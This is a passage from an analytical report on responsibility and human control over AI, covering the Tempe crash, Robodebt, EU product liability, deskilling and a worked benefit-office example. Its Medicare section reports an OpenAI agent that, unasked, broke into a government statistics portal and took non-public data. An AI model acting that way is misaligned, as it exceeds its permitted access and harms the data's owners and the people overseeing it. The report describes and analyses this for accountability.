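Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are good because they can help people deal with tragic choices, in which a person can't meet both of two serious obligations and wrongs someone whatever she does. Doctors faced such choices early in the COVID-19 pandemic when they had more patients than ventilators. People can pretend that the choice isn't tragic, pass it to someone else or make it and live with the guilt. Passing it on usually just moves the distress to others, such as the moderators who watch violent videos so that other users of a social network don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so people can hand it a tragic choice with less distress overall, provided they accept that nobody will be to blame for the result.

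The benefit office's emergency fund might cover forty grants when sixty families need one equally badly. Few caseworkers would want to choose, and the twenty families who get nothing would gain little by hating whoever chose. Drawing lots would spare the caseworker, as software would. Danaher accepts lotteries for evenly balanced cases but thinks software can do better when many considerations compete. He limits the argument to tragic choices and to systems that people have good reason to trust, and he warns that anyone who delegates too often may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

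Danaher answers Di Nucci by separating the decision to delegate a choice from the choice itself. Two parties who take a dispute to an arbitrator can be blameless for doing so even if the arbitrator's ruling is open to criticism. This argument is convincing for the caseworker but less so for the council, which decided that the fund would cover only forty grants. If the letter mentions only the software's ranking, the twenty families may mistake a political choice for misfortune. Danaher considers a similar objection about "agency laundering", in which someone obscures their part in an outcome by handing the decision over. Somebody still has to explain the size of the fund, even if nobody deserves blame for the ranking.

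### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across an avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, but she was looking at her phone. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. Uber's designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. They had also delayed emergency manoeuvres by one second to avoid braking for false alarms, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off while their software drove.

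The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also named contributing factors at Uber and in the state government, as well as Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

| | What the NTSB found | What the criminal law did |
|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | She was looking at her phone instead of monitoring the car and the road | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020; she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation |
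| Uber's self-driving unit | It assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators badly and did too little against complacency, because of an inadequate safety culture | A prosecutor announced in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company |
| Arizona's transport department | It did not oversee tests of automated vehicles sufficiently | No charge |

Vasquez was in what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The operator is an easy target because she was the last person who could have acted, even if she had little control over how the system behaved.

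The description fits Vasquez only in part. She had a working brake pedal and neglected her one main duty, so she deserved some of the blame, but she carried far more than her share. Uber gave her the job of watching a machine she rarely had to correct. Some months before the crash, it had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. It could review video of its operators but seldom did, so it missed the chance to discover that she was using her phone.

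Only one person was found legally to blame, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also attribute some moral culpability to Uber, which chose to test technology that wasn't yet safe on public roads, and to the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. The crash doesn't support Matthias's argument, since anyone who designs a car for city streets can foresee that people will cross them in the wrong place.

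### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had even less to do with unpredictable machines. From 2015 to 2019 the government used it to reclaim welfare payments from people it believed had under-reported their earnings. Entitlement depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a yearly total. The scheme divided that total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

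Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars between July and December, lost her job, and truthfully reported no income while she received benefits from January to June. The formula credited her with 1,000 dollars in each of the thirteen fortnights when she earned nothing, and the government then demanded that she repay benefits she had been entitled to. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, and many people claim benefits because their earnings aren't steady.

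Until Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch could ask the employer for payslips before raising a debt. The scheme removed most of this work and left recipients to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they didn't respond, the system used their average income. In a 2021 judgment, the Federal Court said the scheme had unlawfully claimed at least 1.76 billion dollars from about 433,000 people.

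In July 2023, a Royal Commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014 that averaging in this way would need a change in the law. The proposal to cabinet omitted this advice, and the scheme went ahead without new legislation. The commission criticised ministers who failed to ask obvious questions, senior officials who kept doubts from them, and lawyers who gave way to pressure. Ministers could say that they had relied on their departments, one department could blame the other, and junior staff could say that they had followed instructions.

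Anyone with a calculator could have predicted what the formula would do, so nobody could use Matthias's excuse. But responsibility was spread widely enough to delay an answer for years. The commission named individuals and put referrals for possible civil or criminal proceedings in a sealed chapter. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that twelve current and former officials had breached their code of conduct. The government repaid the money it had collected and agreed to further compensation. Most victims got their money back well before they got a full explanation, and no official faced consequences until after both.

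### The Medicare portal

Australia soon had a case involving a much more autonomous machine, an OpenAI agent running without the safeguards usual in the company's public models. In June 2026 the agent was researching medical spending when, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme. It read some of the portal's program files and settings and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

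After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs, and by 12 August it had documented the breach. On 10 September it emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, receives security tips from the public. Staff there noticed the email the following afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office heard of the breach nine days after the email arrived. The agency waited 83 days for OpenAI's warning, and the company knew what had happened for at least 29 of them.

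OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he admitted the company "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner". He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. While OpenAI stayed silent, Services Australia couldn't demand an explanation for a harm it didn't know about.

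The break-in and the delay call for different judgements. Nobody told the agent to break in, and in June OpenAI could not have known about the Hugging Face attack, which took place in July. To that extent, Matthias's excuse applies to the company. But OpenAI had chosen to let an agent with fewer safeguards than usual reach other people's websites, and how much blame it deserves depends on what its staff already knew about such agents. Machine autonomy does not excuse the delay, because people at OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks and decided when to report it.

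Australian law seems to have required little of AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that breach notifications were at their discretion, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told the inquiry they had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime.

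On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all eighteen recommendations of a government review. He promised mandatory reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties, in legislation planned for 2027. The government will also consider an offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. This could avoid Matthias's first premise, because prosecutors would have to show that a company took too few precautions, not that it foresaw the particular act. Companies would still need to know which precautions the law expects. The government has also withheld part of its own explanation. It released the review's recommendations but not its findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

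### What the new Product Liability Directive settles

The European Union has concentrated on compensation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI, is a product. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. Liability is strict, so an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm, but not that anyone was careless.

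This largely settles who pays for an injury like the child's in Matthias's example. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers are also liable for defects that come from updates, or from a lack of necessary security updates, while the product is under their control.

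Because a defect in complex software can be very hard to prove, the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if the claim is plausible. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely, though the manufacturer may rebut the presumption.

The company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product. Member states may restrict this defence, which is already narrow because the company's own ignorance is not enough. Still, it could leave a victim uncompensated in the case that worried Matthias, where a learning machine does something nobody had reason to expect.

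The family that lost its home would probably get nothing under the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as missing rent money, or discrimination by itself. The family would have to rely on an appeal or national rules about the liability of public authorities. The European Commission proposed a separate directive in 2022 to make it easier to sue those at fault for harm done by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

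Strict liability also leaves blame open by design, because a court can order a manufacturer to pay without deciding whether anyone behaved badly. The disclosure rules may give a claimant something like an explanation, but only if she sues, and only through evidence necessary for her case. A company that wants to keep the evidence secret can offer to settle before a court orders disclosure. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. The public learned what had gone wrong from the NTSB, which could investigate whether or not anyone sued.

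## Whether people keep the ability to take control back

Compensating one family does not stop the benefit office's software from wrongly refusing the next. To prevent that, people have to take over the decisions, at least until the supplier repairs the fault. Besides a stop button and an official with the authority to press it, the office needs caseworkers who can decide claims without the software, enough hours for them to do so, and records and procedures that don't depend on it. The office can lose all of these while the official keeps her formal authority to intervene.

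An office can lose the ability to take work back from software without anyone making a foolish decision. One year, it stops teaching new caseworkers to calculate income, because the software gets the sums right. The next year, it leaves some posts vacant. Later it closes a paper archive that nobody has opened for months. Each step saves money and only slightly reduces what the office could do by hand, but the reductions compound. If each step preserves 90 per cent of the remaining ability, about 35 per cent is left after ten steps. A manager who compares each proposal only with last year's arrangement won't notice how much has been lost overall. She also gets the savings while she is in the job, but it may be her successor who needs the fallback and doesn't have it.

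### Losing the skill

People who delegate a task get less of the repetition and correction that maintain a skill, which was one of Bainbridge's ironies of automation. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The clinics then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4 per cent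 of patients before the software was introduced and in 22.4 per cent when working without it afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists, who may have had fewer adenomas to find. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex but had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which affects how much they find. The fall was also larger in the two clinics that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the doctors' detection rate was low by American standards, so the result may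 not carry over to the United States. Budzyń and colleagues later described their study as hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

A later Norwegian trial suggests the opposite. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

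| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. But for the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a possible fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all of them had gained practice in the meantime, which could hide a loss.

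The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. They also describe *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year, single-centre study in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline. If the loss is temporary, a hospital's doctors could recover after a few weeks without AI, but their detection would still be worse on the first day of a breakdown.

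A more lasting loss may occur among people who never learn the skill. *KI und Arbeitsmarkt* ("AI and the labour market", May 2026) is a briefing for the Austrian parliament by the Austrian Academy of Sciences' Institute of Technology Assessment (ÖAW-ITA). It is mostly about jobs, and finds the evidence on them contradictory. But it also points out that checking an AI system takes judgement and experience, and that using AI can make both harder to acquire. Employers may use the software to save on entry-level posts, and beginners who rely on it may learn less from older colleagues. The briefing cites the Polish study and adds no data of its own, so this remains a plausible warning. If it is right, the benefit office might not notice the loss for ten years, until the caseworkers who learned the job by hand retire.

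### Running out of time

Skilled people can also have too much to check. Software developers submit a change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their output of pull requests within a year.

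They succeeded in the tenth month. The average active developer produced 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, compared with 21.2 a month in early 2025. The company's total output of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them rose only to 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to software:

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end |
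|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes that no colleague reviewed rose from 11 to 32 per cent. Because the total number of changes had also tripled, there were roughly nine times as many unreviewed changes. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. Approving without comment doesn't prove that the reviewer hadn't read the change, but it is what one would expect from someone who had run out of time.

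He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, although this measure misses faults that take a long time to appear. AI explains only part of the increase in output. Developers chose when to start using the tools, and the researchers' main estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The company paid for unlimited use of AI, so other companies may see smaller gains and less pressure on reviewers.

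The evidence from public software projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few very productive people may account for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that developers closed most joint human-AI changes without any explicit review.

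Lack of time makes lack of skill worse. A caseworker who has forgotten the rules can look them up if she has an hour, but not if she has four minutes. ÖAW-ITA warns that deskilling and heavier workloads together can systematically undermine the human final decision that is supposed to guarantee quality.

### Having nothing to go back to

Suppose 600 housing claims arrive each week and each takes an hour to decide by hand. Fifteen caseworkers working forty hours a week can keep up. After software takes over most of the decisions, the office keeps only five caseworkers. If the official in charge then turns the software off, those five can decide 200 claims a week, and 400 more join the queue. If hiring and training ten new caseworkers takes six months, about 10,400 tenants will be waiting by the time they start. The official may reasonably decide to leave faulty software running, because stopping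 it would hurt more tenants than the fault does.

The office would need more than staff to take control back. The supplier may store case histories in a form that only its own program can read, and the office's manual may explain how to operate the software but no longer how to assess a claim. Other organisations may also depend on the system, such as a tax authority that takes its income figures directly from it. By the time the office understands the software's faults well enough to want them fixed, changing the software has become expensive, a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma.

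In May 2021, criminals used ransomware to lock the computers of Ireland's public health service. Hospitals went back to pen and paper and cancelled many appointments, and full recovery took months. But doctors could still examine patients and decide on treatment. An organisation that had also delegated those judgements to its computers would have had much less to fall back on.

### When institutions need people less

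A city council can force the benefit office to hire caseworkers again, but only if councillors care what tenants want. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), ask what would happen if institutions in general stopped needing people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and buying for instance, and partly because they depend on people's work and participation.
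2. AI may become a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, including making decisions.
3. Competition pushes companies and states to use the substitute, even if they would rather not.
4. As institutions depend less on people, they have less reason to serve them, and people's attempts to steer them carry less weight.
5. People may therefore lose influence gradually and be unable to get it back.

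A government funded by taxes on wages needs citizens who are healthy, educated and willing to work. If most of its revenue came from taxing AI companies, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Governments also need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, while machines that replaced them might not. Culture depends on people too, because ideas have survived only when people passed them on. If AI systems wrote most of what people read and kept many of them company, ideas could spread without benefiting the people who absorb them. The economy, the state and culture also affect one another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can still pay for lobbying and advertising to weaken laws that might have protected people.

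The concern that people could lose the ability to take control back differs from Danaher's worry about algocracy, which was about whether citizens can understand and take part in decisions. People could lose this ability even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked and none seized power.

One objection is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners do well in many democracies because they vote, and shareholders control companies they have never worked for. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' rights rest on a state that still needs other people's work, so their example doesn't show what would happen if the state needed no one's work. Oil revenue is a partial comparison, because it also lets governments depend less on taxing their citizens. Many oil-rich governments are repressive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.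 This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government comes to depend less on its citizens, and that people should build them beforehand.

Being needed isn't enough to protect people. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people and treated them with extreme cruelty. Participation protects people only if they can withhold it, as workers do in a strike. This weakens the premise that institutions serve the people they depend on, but it doesn't refute the argument, because people who aren't needed have nothing to withhold.

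AI advisers could warn people and help them organise, but good advice to individuals doesn't remove the competition between them. A company whose adviser warns against replacing its staff will still lose customers to a cheaper rival that has replaced its own. People would need laws or agreements that bind everyone, and would have to make them while they still had the influence to do so.

I think the argument works best as a conditional. If AI can replace people in nearly all roles, people can't count on institutions to keep serving them because the institutions need them. The argument doesn't show how likely this is or how soon it might happen. Earlier machines took over many tasks but also created demand for people elsewhere, and ÖAW-ITA considers the evidence on AI and jobs too unclear to extrapolate from.

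### Skills that nobody misses

People have given up many skills without regret. Few drivers can start a car with a hand crank, and few accountants could add up a long column of figures as fast as their predecessors did. The time saved can go to better uses. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, which takes an optimistic view of AI in medicine, suggests automating documentation, billing and scheduling. A caseworker who no longer copies figures between forms could spend the time phoning the tenant about her late report.

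The same argument may apply to colonoscopy. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) interpret its result as "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise one part of a task less and attend more to others. With software to detect growths, a doctor might take more care to inspect every fold of the bowel. They argue that this shift is unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the software is absent or wrong. If the software is nearly always available, what doctors find with it matters most. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection for doctors at every level of skill.

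The Polish figures give less support to this hopeful reading. Doctors there found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when they used AI and 22.4 per cent when they worked without it during the same period. The rate with AI was no better than the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before AI was introduced. A hospital that compared only examinations from the later period would have concluded that the software improved detection, when it may only have made up for a drop in the doctors' unaided detection rate. However, the difference between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent could easily be chance, and doctors may have improved in unmeasured ways.

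Losing a skill is fairly harmless when people can tell that the machine has failed, replace it quickly and check it without the lost skill. A pocket calculator meets all three conditions. The benefit office's software may meet none, because a wrongful refusal looks like a rightful one, there is no spare system, and only someone who can assess a claim can recognise the mistake.

### Testing whether the office could manage without it

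An office can test its dependence before it needs to intervene. van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well doctors do with it and without it. For the benefit office, three tests would cover most of what it could lose:

| Test | What the office does | Result that should worry it |
|---|---|---|
| Drill without the system | Caseworkers decide a random sample of claims by hand | They make more mistakes than last year or take much longer |
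| Tested fallback | The office runs a branch for a week without the software, using only its current staff and records | Claims pile up faster than the office could hire people to clear them |
| Measured override skill | Someone plants wrong recommendations among correct ones | Caseworkers miss most of the wrong ones or change many correct ones |

A drill has to be large enough to detect a decline. If caseworkers used to decide 90 per cent of claims correctly and now manage 85, the office would need nearly 700 claims from each period to have a good chance of noticing the drop. An annual drill with fifty claims would probably miss it.

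The office could copy the Polish clinics and switch the software off on some days, say one randomly chosen day in ten. Caseworkers would stay in practice, and managers would get a continuous record of how well caseworkers decide without the software. But if the software makes fewer mistakes, this practice would lead to more wrongful refusals. Suppose again that caseworkers wrongly refuse sixty of every thousand entitled tenants and the software forty. Working by hand one day in ten would then add about two wrongful refusals per thousand, unless a colleague checked that day's refusals before the letters went out.

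## Whether the values can be weighed against one another

An office that has its caseworkers decide claims by hand one day in ten accepts a few more wrongful refusals so that it can still manage without its software. Whether this is justified depends on how much that ability matters compared with getting today's claims right. People often say that an office must "balance" such things, but they mean different things by this. Some picture machine autonomy and human control as opposite ends of a line and look for a point between them. Others mean that accuracy, dignity and other values all count, and that somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for another. A better design can sometimes increase both autonomy and control, but the office still has to decide how many mistakes to accept for the sake of a tenant's dignity.

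### One line or two dimensions

Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation make it easy to picture automation and human control as opposite ends of a single line, because the person does less at each higher level. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this picture misleads designers into thinking that more automation always means less human control. He puts the two on separate axes and urges designers to aim for high levels of both.

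A phone camera does this well. It sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaking hands, while the user sees the picture before she takes it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of her friend, she can tap her friend's face. Shneiderman also compares four ways to give a patient pain relief after surgery:

| | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| **Much human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose, and a lock blocks another dose for six to ten minutes | The patient squeezes a trigger, software fits the dose to her condition and prevents an overdose, and hospital staff monitor all the pumps |
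| **Little human control** | A drip delivers a fixed dose | A machine sets the dose from body sensors and the time of day |

The machine that relies on sensors alone can't measure how much pain the patient feels. The trigger gives her more control without removing any automation. Both the camera and the pump work because the user knows what she wants, soon notices whether she got it, and can try again. Shneiderman's claim is convincing where these conditions hold.

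The conflict returns when a machine has to act faster than a person can review its action. Shneiderman accepts this for airbags, pacemakers and defensive weapons, and relies on careful design, testing and monitoring instead of case-by-case review. Engineers can control how airbags behave in general, but nobody can approve a particular one before it inflates. Liu and Xu give the example of trading software that could destabilise a market before traders react, which would make the traders' authority meaningless. Shneiderman is less worried about markets, because managers with good records of the trades can often repair the damage. Nobody can do that after a defensive missile has hit an airliner, so the conflict is most serious when an action is both fast and irreversible. A benefit office has more choice, because its caseworkers are limited to four minutes per file by a budget, and the council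 could pay for more time.

The two dimensions are also hard to measure, and Shneiderman leaves objective measures to future research. He presents spell-checking as automation that preserves the user's control, whereas *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review sympathetic to his framework, classes a word processor with a spell-checker as low in both automation and control. If even a spell-checker can be classified so differently, a software supplier can easily claim that its product is high in both.

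### Four rules for conflicting values

Designers can try to remove a conflict between values before anyone has to choose between them. *Design for Human Autonomy* (van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this: specifying a value differently and inventing a new design. For example, the benefit office might first take dignity to require that a caseworker decide every claim. If it later decides that dignity requires a caseworker only for refusals, it can automate the grants. When a conflict remains, the office needs a rule for choosing between the values.

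One rule is a weighted sum, in which the office scores each option on each value, multiplies the scores by weights and picks the option with the highest total. The best-known version is cost-benefit analysis, which usually converts everything into money (encyclopedia entry, *Cost–Benefit Analysis*). People who think decisions should go to the better decision-maker tend to favour this rule, because it includes every gain and loss and lets others inspect the weights.

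Slides published by KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, give an example in which designers have to choose between privacy and explainability, because an AI system that explains itself better may reveal more personal data. The designers give privacy a weight of 3 and explainability a weight of 2. This report added the names of the designs.

| Design | Privacy score | Explainability score | Weighted total |
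|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| Even | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Explainable | 2 | 5 | 16 |

The private design wins with these weights, but the explainable one would win if the weights were equal. The even design can't win with any weights, because it beats the private design only if explainability weighs more than privacy, and it beats the explainable design only if privacy weighs more than twice as much as explainability.

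The even design does win if the designers require a score of at least 3 on both values. This second rule sets fixed limits first and then chooses the option with the best results among those that meet them. People who believe that some decisions must stay with humans favour it because it allows no gain in accuracy to justify crossing a limit. Its weakness is that it treats a tiny breach the same as a huge one. A design that scored 2.9 on privacy and 5 on explainability would fail, though many people would prefer it to the even design.

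Proportionality is a rule that European courts use when a public authority restricts someone's rights for a legitimate purpose. A court asks three questions:

1. Is the measure suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the purpose?
2. Is it necessary, or would a milder measure achieve the purpose equally well?
3. Is the burden on the person excessive compared with the benefit?

This rule fits the view that institutions must hold control, because an authority has to justify itself at each step to a body that can reject its reasons.

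The last rule is to supervise a system more closely when its mistakes would be more serious or harder to undo. The EU's AI Act broadly follows this rule by banning some uses, imposing strict duties on high-risk ones and leaving most others fairly free. Supporters of meaningful human control have reason to like this approach, because they think a care robot must respond to human reasons better than a shop robot must. But somebody still has to decide which harms count as serious.

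Each of the four views is compatible with more than one rule. For example, someone who wants decisions made by whichever decides better, human or machine, could still accept a fixed limit on machines that might kill many people at once.

### An example with 100,000 claims

Suppose the benefit office receives 100,000 claims a year. Its software would grant 80,000 and refuse 20,000, and 5 per cent of its decisions are wrong in each group. The caseworkers are the ones from the earlier example, whose review raises the error rate to 5.85 per cent because they spoil more correct decisions than they repair wrong ones. The office can choose between three arrangements:

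| Arrangement | Wrongful refusals | Undeserved payments | All errors | Refusals without a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Software decides every claim | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| B. Caseworkers review every claim | 2,880 | 2,970 | 5,850 | 0 |
| C. Software grants claims, and caseworkers review refusals | 600 | 4,570 | 5,170 | 0 |

Under C, the software makes 4,000 errors among its grants, and 1,170 errors remain among the refusals after review. C results in 680 fewer errors than B in total, and it protects tenants from refusal by a machine just as well. It also takes a fifth as much of the caseworkers' time, so with the hours B would require, they could spend twenty minutes on each refusal instead of four.

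Choosing between A and C requires a weight. Let *w* be the badness of one refusal without a person, measured in errors. A then has a total badness of 5,000 + 20,000*w*, while C's is 5,170. C is better if:

*w* > 170 / 20,000 = 0.0085

The office should therefore choose C if it would accept one more error to spare about 118 tenants a refusal by machine. If it had considered only A and B, human review would have been worthwhile only for a *w* above 0.0425, five times the threshold for C. Anyone whose weight lies between the two thresholds would then have chosen full automation only because nobody had thought of C.

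The threshold also depends on how accurate the software is. If 1 per cent of its decisions were wrong and the caseworkers were no better at checking them, C would add 514 errors and the threshold would rise to 0.0257. If 20 per cent were wrong, C would make fewer errors than A, and the office could choose it even if it gave dignity no weight.

These totals count all errors as equally bad. C makes 400 fewer wrongful refusals than A but 570 more undeserved payments, and some people would accept that trade-off even if they didn't mind machines refusing people. A minister who cares mainly about undeserved payments might prefer B, which makes the fewest, although it wrongly refuses 2,880 tenants.

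In the example, the other rules avoid weighing to different degrees. A fixed limit against refusals without a person excludes A and leaves C as the option with the fewest errors. Grading oversight by risk also leads to C, provided the office considers a refusal riskier than a grant. Proportionality is less conclusive. Full automation is suitable for reducing errors, and it may count as necessary because C, the milder option, leaves 170 more errors. A court would then have to decide whether avoiding 170 errors justifies refusing 20,000 people by machine, which requires some view of how much each matters.

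### Values that share no scale

A defender of dignity may object to *w* itself. The philosopher Agnes Callard, in Cato Unbound's *When Economics Fails* (2019), follows Kant in saying that a human being has "a dignity, rather than a price", and concludes that one person can't simply make up for the loss of another. A tenant could likewise say that the office wrongs her by letting a machine refuse her, and that one fewer mistake in somebody else's file does not make up for that.

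Philosophers call two options incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Incommensurable Values* sets out an argument that such options exist, using Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, neither of which seems better to her. If the careers were equal, a slight improvement in the legal career would make it the better choice. But she may well remain undecided after the improvement, which suggests that the careers were never equal. A councillor who can't choose between A and C might likewise remain undecided even if a programmer removed ten errors from A.

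Some philosophers reply that "better" is merely vague, as "bald" is, so it has borderline cases. Ruth Chang thinks instead that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. She would say that Mozart and Michelangelo are on a par in creativity, because neither was more creative but their gifts were too different to be equal. On either account, the councillor may fail to give an exact weight without being confused or badly informed.

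A more practical reply is that people reveal weights whenever they choose. In Cato Unbound's *Radicalism, Replaceability, and Bounded Obligations* (2019), Callard reports that the economist Tyler Cowen answered her by saying that governments have to make policy decisions and can't do so without assuming that lives are commensurable. Economists also try to infer weights from behaviour. King's *Contextually-responsive cost-benefit analysis* describes how researchers compare wages in dangerous and safer jobs to estimate what people expect to be paid for risking their lives. If the office picks A, it acts as though *w* were at most 0.0085, even if nobody has ever mentioned the number. Herlitz, Hassoun and Esposito (2020) similarly argue that poverty measures that combine several dimensions involve trade-offs even when nobody states them, and that equal weights need justifying too.

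The office does have to choose, and refusing to discuss weights may only hide the trade-off. But a choice reveals less than the reply implies. A council might choose C because it accepts a fixed limit, and would have done so however many errors this added. Other people's choices may follow no stable weight. Many New York judges, for example, made bail decisions that fitted no consistent way of trading off the risks. Even a stable weight shows only how people chose, not whether they chose well, since a council that despised its tenants would reveal a very low *w*.

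Treating dignity as infinitely valuable doesn't solve the problem either. Oxford University Press's *Cost-benefit analysis* notes that if a human life had infinite value, it would be hard to explain why saving more lives is better than saving fewer. Similarly, if a single refusal by a machine were infinitely bad, reducing refusals from 20,000 to 100 would achieve nothing.

The office may not need an exact weight. If the councillors agree only that *w* lies between 0.01 and 0.1, C is better than A throughout that range, because the threshold is 0.0085. With the improved software, the threshold rises to 0.0257, which falls inside the range, so the ranking depends on the exact weight. *Effectiveness analysis and value incommensurability* (2025) discusses replacing a single measure of benefits and costs with several. The office could do this by publishing all four columns of its table and letting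 the council choose openly. The council should then keep to its decision unless something relevant changes. If it keeps switching between options when neither seems better, it may accept a slightly worse version each time and end up with an arrangement clearly worse than the first.

### When human autonomy conflicts with itself

Even people who care about a single value may have to weigh parts of it against each other. *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) distinguishes three things automated driving can change that bear on human autonomy: people's control over driving decisions, their freedom to pursue a good life by travelling, and their influence over transport policy.

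Control over driving decisions is a reason to prefer partial automation. A driver shows care or recklessness in how fast she goes and how much room she gives a cyclist, and a fully automated car makes these choices for her. She could set some preferences beforehand, but Santoni de Sio and Fossa doubt that this indirect control would be enough.

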